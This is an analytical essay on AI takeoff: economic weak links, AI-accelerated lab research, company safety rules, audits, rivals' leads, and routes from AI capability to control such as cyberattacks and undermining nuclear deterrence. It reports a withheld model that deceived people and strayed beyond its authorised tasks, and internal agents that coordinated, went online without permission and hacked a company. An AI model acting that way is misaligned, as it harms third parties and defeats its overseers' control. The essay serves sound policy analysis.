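Firms also have good reason to wait while AI is unreliable. If an AI that succeeds on 70% of tasks gets the same 70% right every time, a firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest. If it could fail unpredictably at any task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that models' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

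### Why output follows the slowest task

The economist Charles Jones draws a similar conclusion from the history of computing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculations to do. Jones calls tasks like this, which hold back the others, "weak links".

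Weak-link models apply the formula used earlier for compute and research labour to every task in the economy, with σ below 1. If σ is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, the limits are the same as under Amdahl's law. Unlimited output from half the tasks only doubles total output, and most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

Output would rise further if people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. In the half-automated case, twice as many people could do the remaining work, so output would quadruple if labour were the only input. But those people would have to retrain and their employers would have to reorganise, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

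In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested the idea on American history. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines had raised output mainly by taking over new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations have output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration. They warn that their numbers are likely to change, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than he considers possible. Timing is the main disagreement, because weak links hold growth back only until machines can do those tasks.

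### What happened to software output in 2026?

Software is a good test of both arguments because programmers adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against the idea that AI merely produces more bad code. However, developers under orders to double their output may have split their work into smaller changes, so useful output could have risen by less.

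Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Weak links could explain most of that gap. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work. They also decide what to build, test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. If AI makes a third of the work 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) and changes nothing else, the whole job becomes 1.27 times as fast. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, but partly by luck, since the third is a rough guess and 180% is the top of a range. Still, Jones and Narayanan would both predict a large gain in one task and a small gain in finished products.

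The effect on the wider economy is smaller still. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, but calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

So far, the sceptics are right that AI has changed the economy much more slowly than it has improved. We can infer less from the data about what happens next. Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which growth eventually becomes explosive and another in which a few tasks always need people, and output per person is remarkably similar in both for 75 years. The software figures could also change quickly if AI learned to do the rest of an engineer's job. If every part of the work became 2.8 times as fast, releases could rise by 180% too.

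### Research that needs no customers

AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, and they can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers, licences or public approval. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that slow adoption elsewhere would hardly slow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Six months later, Furman still saw no large productivity gains in the wider economy.

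Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, takes the argument further in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their computing power to speed up AI development. Superintelligent AI could then exist in a data centre while the outside world looked much the same. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a basic difference between the two views is that superintelligence develops in relative isolation in *AI 2027*, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback from people using AI in the real world.

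Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted somewhat. In 2025 they wrote that their argument that AI's impact would be slow would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Developing a medical treatment, for instance, can require clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years.

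He also expects self-improvement to work better for speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, than for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. In the team's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Chan and colleagues, however, cite a paper by an automated system that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so the two results are compatible.

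If AI remains poor at open-ended research, an intelligence explosion may not happen, but the cause would be AI's lack of creativity rather than resistance from institutions such as hospitals and courts. Slow adoption can still affect AI laboratories, because disappointing sales would make the next data centre harder to finance. However, a software explosion could go ahead on existing chips.

AI could also become dangerous quickly even if it changes the economy slowly. Jones points out that weak links hold back the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because damaging one link can stop a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do little for medicine by itself, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system.

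### Could governments clear the way?

Institutions can also speed up a technology. Alexander's example is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. He expects governments that fear falling behind a rival to give superintelligent AI similar support, perhaps including special economic zones where ordinary regulations don't apply. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence could itself influence officials to cut red tape.

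The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter that criticised *AI 2027*, expects much more resistance. Leaders might shut a project down in the name of national security, and millions of people might protest about losing their jobs. Or officials might not understand what had happened and treat a superintelligence as another amusing demonstration. People can resist in these ways only if they know what a company is doing, and they might have little to react to until an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory was well advanced.

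Willow Run shows that a determined government can remove years of delay. But it took three years even with nearly unlimited money and Ford's existing workforce and expertise. Alexander himself doubts that industry would convert in one year, as it does in *AI 2027*.

### Would a company stop itself?

A company's own rules can take effect faster than anything else, since its managers can halt a project the same day. Following those rules can mean giving up a planned release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

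The delay was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that it matched Anthropic's best public model on the ECI, the combined capability index. So OpenAI gave up a release without losing its place at the frontier. A rule about releases also leaves a company free to use the model in its own research, and that use is what would matter in an intelligence explosion.

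Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is more relevant to the problem because it concerns the pace of research. But Anthropic itself decides when it has met the threshold and can rewrite the policy.

Competition puts the most pressure on these rules when they matter most. A company that is far ahead can wait a month, but if rivals are close behind and AI is doubling the pace of research, waiting that month means giving up twice as much progress. Alexander concludes that in a fast takeoff, safety would depend on a company's leaders, its alignment researchers and how strongly other employees objected. He suggests making companies publish their arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people would examine their plans instead of tens.

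### Outside audits

The White House has begun to add outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

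Because all six companies face the same deadline, hiring an auditor doesn't put any of them behind the others. The agreement doesn't cover other developers, including those in China. The commitments are also voluntary, so an auditor's objection would slow a company only if its managers, its investors or the government acted on it.

Auditors also need to see the evidence, and Anthropic, for instance, could refuse METR's requests for data. Assessments may also be too slow, since METR's took eleven weeks. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles about every 12 days by the 17th month of an intelligence explosion, so it would double at least six times during an assessment that long. By the end, the auditors would be describing a system the company no longer used. To keep up, they would have to work inside the company all the time and have authority to object before it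 used a new model.

### Laws on internal use

Laws could constrain companies more tightly, but most current ones don't properly address how companies use AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies should report about it. A company could therefore automate much of its research without the government knowing.

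They propose that governments consider standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve and how companies divide their computing power between experiments and AI workers. Independent examiners could also test a model before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power stations. Stricter rules could limit how much capability rises in a given period, or let authorities pause particular research jobs in a data centre.

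These measures would cover the research that product rules miss. A legal limit would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because domestic rivals would have to obey it too. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

Timing is the biggest weakness. Alexander doubts that anyone could pass safety legislation during an explosion that lasted about a year. Chan and colleagues agree that progress would outpace normal policymaking, and want governments to prepare powers in advance and activate them when the evidence justifies it. A limit already in law could take effect within days, but a legislature that starts drafting after an explosion begins will probably be too late.

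### A pause

A pause would slow AI more than any other measure, but its effect depends on what it covers. A ban on new data centres would slow progress that needs more chips without stopping companies from improving software on the chips they have. To prevent a software explosion, governments would have to restrict what companies do with existing chips, which is harder to check from outside than data centre construction.

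Any country that paused alone would also give its rivals time to overtake it. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them. Introducing his November 2026 debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Patel wrote that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, America should stop antagonising China.

He subtitled the episode "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," which sums up a case against pausing immediately. Governments might lose patience with an early pause and lift it before the most dangerous period. But waiting for convincing evidence is also risky, because a software explosion could leave only months between that evidence and superhuman AI. Governments can avoid some of this dilemma by preparing a pause in advance, agreeing on inspections and conditions without stopping AI development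 yet.

### What would count against the sceptics?

The clearest economic sign that AI was getting past the tasks that now hold it back would be finished work catching up with AI-assisted activity. For example, software releases and downloads might begin to grow almost as fast as coding. It would be even stronger evidence if, within a few years, hospitals or courts let AI make important decisions without human approval, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect such institutions to be among the slowest to do so.

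Outsiders could watch whether research inside AI companies keeps speeding up while sales and public use grow slowly, and whether the companies' best internal models pull further ahead of the ones they sell. Both would suggest that the companies no longer depend much on the outside world. Kapoor and colleagues plan to regularly repeat their tests of AI on open-ended research. If expert reviewers began to accept the papers AI writes in these tests, that would weaken one of the sceptics' main reasons for doubting that AI can take over research.

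The real test of the safety rules will come when following them would hurt a company's business. If a company releases a model that failed its safety tests, or keeps using a withheld model to build the next one, its rules slow AI development less than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if an auditor or regulator stopped a leading company from using a model in its own research for several months, and its competitors had to wait as well.

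## Would the leading developer pull far ahead of its rivals?

AI capability could grow explosively without making any one developer dominant, if several developers advanced at a similar pace. For one to pull far ahead, a lead of a few months would have to become a large gap in capability, and its rivals would have to fail to copy or overtake it.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

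Suppose two developers follow the same path, three months apart. They have equal computing power, and neither learns anything from the other. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 1.6 times as good as the follower's (2^(3/4.5) = 1.59).

If progress accelerates, the ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's grows. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software quality A improves at a rate proportional to A^1.39. The table uses that formula, again with a first doubling of 4.5 months. Both developers start at a quality of 1, the leader in month 0 and the follower in month 3.

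| Month | Leader's software quality | Follower's software quality | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 31 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 17 | 320 | 31 | 10 |

The follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, but three months brings far more progress at the end than at the start. If all the improvement went into running AI with less compute, the leader could run ten times as many AI researchers as its rival on the same chips by month 17. With a nine-month lead, the longest that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined for OpenBrain, it could run about 80 times as many by then.

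The gap widens only while progress accelerates. If r, the returns to research effort, were 0.7 (with λ at 1), the ratio between leader and follower would fall from 1.6 in month 3 to 1.3 in month 17. A limit on how good software can get would also let the follower catch up. If the limit were 100 times the starting level, the leader would reach it around month 16, five to six times ahead, and the follower would draw level three months later. The leader would have only those few months to turn its advantage into something more lasting.

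### How close are rivals now?

The leading American companies are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on the ECI, and Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February. OpenAI's next model then matched Anthropic's best public model, even though Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of research. Faster research at one company has therefore not yet produced a visible lead.

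China's best model is close behind the leader. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models lag by looking up when a public closed model first reached the same score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

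The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public benchmarks, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that one of the same models, China's GLM-5.2, lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. Its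 hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, while its general ability matched that of one from December 2025.

A model can be months behind and still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, the open model that lags by six to seven months, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

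All these comparisons understate the leader's advantage because they cover only public models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps its best model private for three months, a rival three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the leader. The error could grow in an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten that companies would then release few new models. If so, rivals would appear to catch up while the real gap widened.

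### How rivals catch up

Knowing that a method works can save a rival much of the effort of finding it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI announced o1 with a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its own reasoning model, R1.

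Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, which can help rivals catch up. But the leader can also benefit, because a company known to be ahead attracts talented people and investment more easily.

Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Any company that sells access to its model gives competitors a chance to do this. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of relying on distillation, and in 2026 the American companies strengthened their defences against it. No Chinese company released a major flagship model for the next two months, which many took as confirmation of the accusation.

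In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) calls Moonshot's K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample to the theory that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. Moonshot had already attributed the gains of its previous model, K3, to original design changes. K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot could keep improving after the defences against distillation were in place, but not how much distillation had contributed, since a company can combine its own designs with data it collected earlier.

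Theft could be the fastest way for a rival to close the gap with the leading developer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), warns that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. Stolen weights provide one finished model, while a recipe takes computing power to use but also helps the thief build the next model. The project's war game, described on the AI 2027 website, starts with China already running a stolen copy of the leading company's AI.

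Stolen information still takes time to use, however. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but made its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. In an intelligence explosion, even a few months would be a long delay.

Secrecy might become easier once AI did the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that almost no humans would know the important secrets, and that a company could easily stop its AIs from leaking them. The first point is plausible, but a recent incident described by Chan and colleagues counts against the second. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked another company.

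### Unequal computing power and export controls

A difference in computing power can matter more than a head start. Suppose the two developers in the example start at the same time, but one has fewer chips and so improves half as fast at any given level of software. By month 17, the faster developer is about 70 times ahead, compared with 10 times when they had equal chips and a three-month gap. Theft would help the slower developer only briefly. If it stole all the leader's software in month 14, the leader would be ahead again three months later, by about four times.

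About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That gives America an advantage beyond research. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that if AI could do most jobs, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much AI it could run, as it depends on its workforce today.

But several American companies share that computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each used an average of 7–10% of the world's total in 2025. If China gave most of its chips to one developer, that developer could have about as many as any of the three.

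The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China to preserve its advantage. These controls limit how fast a rival can do its own research, but they don't stop it from copying ideas. K3.1 Pro's short lag suggests that a developer with limited access to chips can follow closely while the leaders publish and sell their work. If the leaders stopped publishing and selling it, that developer's chip shortage would matter much more.

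If China came to lead, it could restrict exports of its own AI in the same way. But it couldn't take back the open-weight models it had already released, so other countries could keep using and learning from them.

### Could a slow takeoff still produce a dominant leader?

A slow takeoff gives rivals more time to copy the leader, so many people expect it to leave several powers in balance. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could take over the world even in a slow takeoff. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI's arrival would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster.

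Kokotajlo argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a project could maintain one without out-inventing the rest of the world, by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything others published. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but a single project can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. Kokotajlo also expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying.

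A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader has 36 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain one idea a month, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the same 36 ideas put it less than four months ahead. By Kokotajlo's original reasoning, the lead needed for dominance also becomes ten times shorter, so the general acceleration alone brings the leader no closer to dominance.

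His analogy is two identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens in the two-developer example, because each developer makes all its own progress. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, it would be as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader would still gain a little distance, but its lead in time would shrink sharply.

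How far a leader pulls ahead depends on how much of the progress it makes itself and keeps secret. Kokotajlo guessed that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A software explosion inside one company would favor the leader more than the economy-wide takeoff he first had in mind, because most of the acceleration would come from the company's own AI researchers, building on results that nobody outside had seen.

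### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought examines whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. When countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes don't change. But once AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth might keep speeding up. In Forethought's illustration, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they don't trade, the larger country's share reaches 86% by the time its economy has grown tenfold.

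Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to leave the others behind, and the United States and its allies together already have that much. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

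The leader would also have to manage without its trading partners. No country can make advanced chips alone, so suddenly ending trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Forethought thinks a country might accept such a loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, since it would soon recover. The country could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms.

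Forethought considers copying a much stronger objection. AI would need workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for instance, who would then make the new robots in Germany. Preventing this would take a large government effort, cost American companies a lot of revenue and possibly drive their customers to Chinese competitors. Americans might also object to impoverishing other democracies.

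Forethought tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely way for this to happen is for America and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might hesitate, since some could later do the same to the rest. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

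A country could also claim unowned resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if each country could claim resources only in proportion to its economy, claiming them would preserve an existing lead without creating one. Forethought considers it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

### The case for several comparable powers

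The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few countries, but never in just one, and they kept one another in check. AI could follow the same pattern, because several companies are now close to the frontier and copying is usually easier than inventing. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI capability could help preserve checks on power.

Rivals could also join forces. Suppose the two-developer example had a second follower, with both followers three months behind the leader. If the followers combined their chips in month 3 and so doubled their pace, they would catch up with the leader in month 6.

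Kokotajlo doubted that coalitions would share AI research well, because progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. That was a reasonable concern in 2019, but it will matter less if AI does the research, since companies can copy an AI researcher. Mistrust would remain a problem, because companies and governments would have to share their most valuable secrets with competitors. They also might not realise how far ahead the leader was until it was too late to catch up.

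Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo started from, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this could happen more quickly if progress sped up. He thought this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company that could gain control of its government wouldn't have to defeat it.

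## How could a lead in capability become control?

A developer that was far ahead in AI would still have to gain power over people who didn't want to obey it. It might attack their computers, neutralise their nuclear weapons, outgrow their economies, win them over, or take control of a government that already has an army. People disagree about how well these methods would work, partly because they disagree about how much power intelligence brings.

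### Does intelligence bring power?

The usual argument that a lead in capability would become control starts with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligent AI might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

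However, humans spent most of their roughly 300,000 years in small bands that had little effect on the rest of the world. They became dominant by accumulating knowledge and cooperating in large numbers, and a person alone in a forest still has little power over chimpanzees. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what one very clever machine could do, but a better guide to what millions of AI workers could do if they shared everything they learned. Automated research would produce that kind of workforce.

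Highly intelligent people often have little power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask readers to imagine the Allies in the Second World War with tens of millions of scientists like Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard. In July 1945 Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms, but Truman never saw the petition. The scientists' work gave enormous power to the government that paid for the project and commanded the bombers. The owner of millions of AI scientists could become powerful in the same way, as long as the AIs followed orders.

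There are also limits to what any planner can predict. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, that fields such as strategic decision-making are too complex and depend too much on chance for far greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Suppose small errors in a political forecast double every month. A planner with information a thousand times as precise could then forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. But a planner who can't predict events can still react to them faster than anyone else, and the people who conquered empires could rarely predict events far ahead.

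### Small forces that conquered empires

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and within about two years he had conquered the Aztec Empire, which had millions of people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports that gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

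Each of the three had only a tiny fraction of his opponents' resources, and Albuquerque's weapons were not much better than those of his opponents. But all three could draw on their countries' experience of conquest and were good at exploiting divisions among their opponents. If advantages like these were enough, an AI, or a group of people with AI advisers, wouldn't have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take control.

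Disease and local allies weaken the comparison. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed many of his men. Smallpox then swept through the city, and he retook it in 1521 after a three-month siege with new local allies, as Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* recounts. Those allies made up most of his army. Pizarro was lucky enough to arrive just as a civil war was ending.

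Disease can't explain the Portuguese conquests, because Europe and Asia already shared most of their diseases. It also can't explain how the East India Company, a private business, gained power in Bengal. In 1757 the company's army, led by Robert Clive, defeated one more than ten times its size, largely because Clive had persuaded an enemy commander to hold back his troops. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

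The conquerors needed allies, but they found them, so this need is not very reassuring. An AI could also look for allies among people who wanted help against their rivals. But people who see a threat coming can adapt. Japan faced far stronger Western navies in the 1850s, yet kept its independence and modernised its army and industry within a few decades.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But the Aztecs knew nothing about Spain before its soldiers arrived, while governments today are watching AI closely, and several have nuclear weapons. The Spanish conquest shows that a small force can sometimes win control of a much larger society, but not that this usually happens.

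### Breaking into computers

Cyberattacks are the route to control that depends least on factories and machines. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, thinks superintelligence could provide a "wonder weapon" that overrides an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems.

Past cyberattacks have had much smaller effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, complicated secrecy rules have hindered them, and they have had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help attackers mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

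With more experts, an attacker could break into far more networks but would struggle to keep the break-ins secret. Suppose an attacker has access to 100 networks, and the defenders of each have a 5% chance of noticing each month. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one notices in the first month, and the others would then know what to look for. The attacker might therefore have to strike soon after getting in. A long blackout could kill many people, but it wouldn't make the survivors obey, and their government could repair the damage and retaliate.

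Defenders will have AI too, and Chan and colleagues note that attacks and defences in cyberspace could both move at the speed of AI. Defensive AI would help less against a leader whose AI was far better than anyone else's. Chan and colleagues also warn that a state could turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one. A cyberattack alone seems more likely to cause chaos than to establish control. It could do more by supporting another route to control, for example by stealing money and computing power or by delaying a nuclear response.

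### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to devastate an attacker even after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways to remove that ability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and forces, or shoot down its missiles.

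AI could help with all three, for instance by combining data from thousands of sensors to detect a submarine's faint traces. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Countries that carry missiles on trucks can cover roads with netting and build decoys. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the government is destroyed. The United States is discussing a missile defence system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

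Even great accuracy wouldn't make a first strike safe. Suppose a rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. Even if missile defences stopped 90% of the surviving weapons, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one nuclear explosion in the attacker's country. In practice, failures would also come in clusters, because missing a single submarine could spare as many as 200 warheads. And no attacker could rehearse the operation against the real targets.

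A lead in capability could matter even if it let a state destroy only some of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think a state gains nothing from being able to destroy 90% of them, because the other 10% would be devastating. But US policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the leading state expected to lose only two, its rivals might have to take its threats more seriously, even if it never attacked.

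Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. He thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented such strikes. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But much of the cost of interceptors and satellites is design, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which political leaders might find easier to accept.

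He expects AI to cut costs about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His example of a winning defence would need a hundredfold cut, to $100,000 per interceptor. A rival could also add cheap decoys, and it would probably have years to respond because it could see the satellites and interceptors going up.

Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset better detection, and that some of the search problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute. MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes a RAND report that compares hiding with finding, among other contests, and favours deception and stronger cyber defences. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025)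 is a collection of essays, produced with RAND, on whether AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. According to Rendall and colleagues, one contributor, James Fearon, thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

A fast takeoff would weaken these reassurances, because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy said the result depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than other states can adapt. Rivals can see new satellites, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how a country analyses data it already collects. But leaders would still have to trust an untested system with their country's survival. A state that could attack might also choose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't try to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union.

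Fear alone could make nuclear war more likely. RAND warned that better AI analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that a rival could find the weapons might undermine deterrence. A frightened government could let more officers order a launch, or build a system that retaliates automatically. Either would make its forces harder to disarm but raise the risk of an accidental war.

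### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A country that feared losing its deterrent might attack the leader's AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building a stable system on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In this system, no state would make an aggressive bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its AI. They might secretly spoil its training runs or, in the extreme, destroy its data centres.

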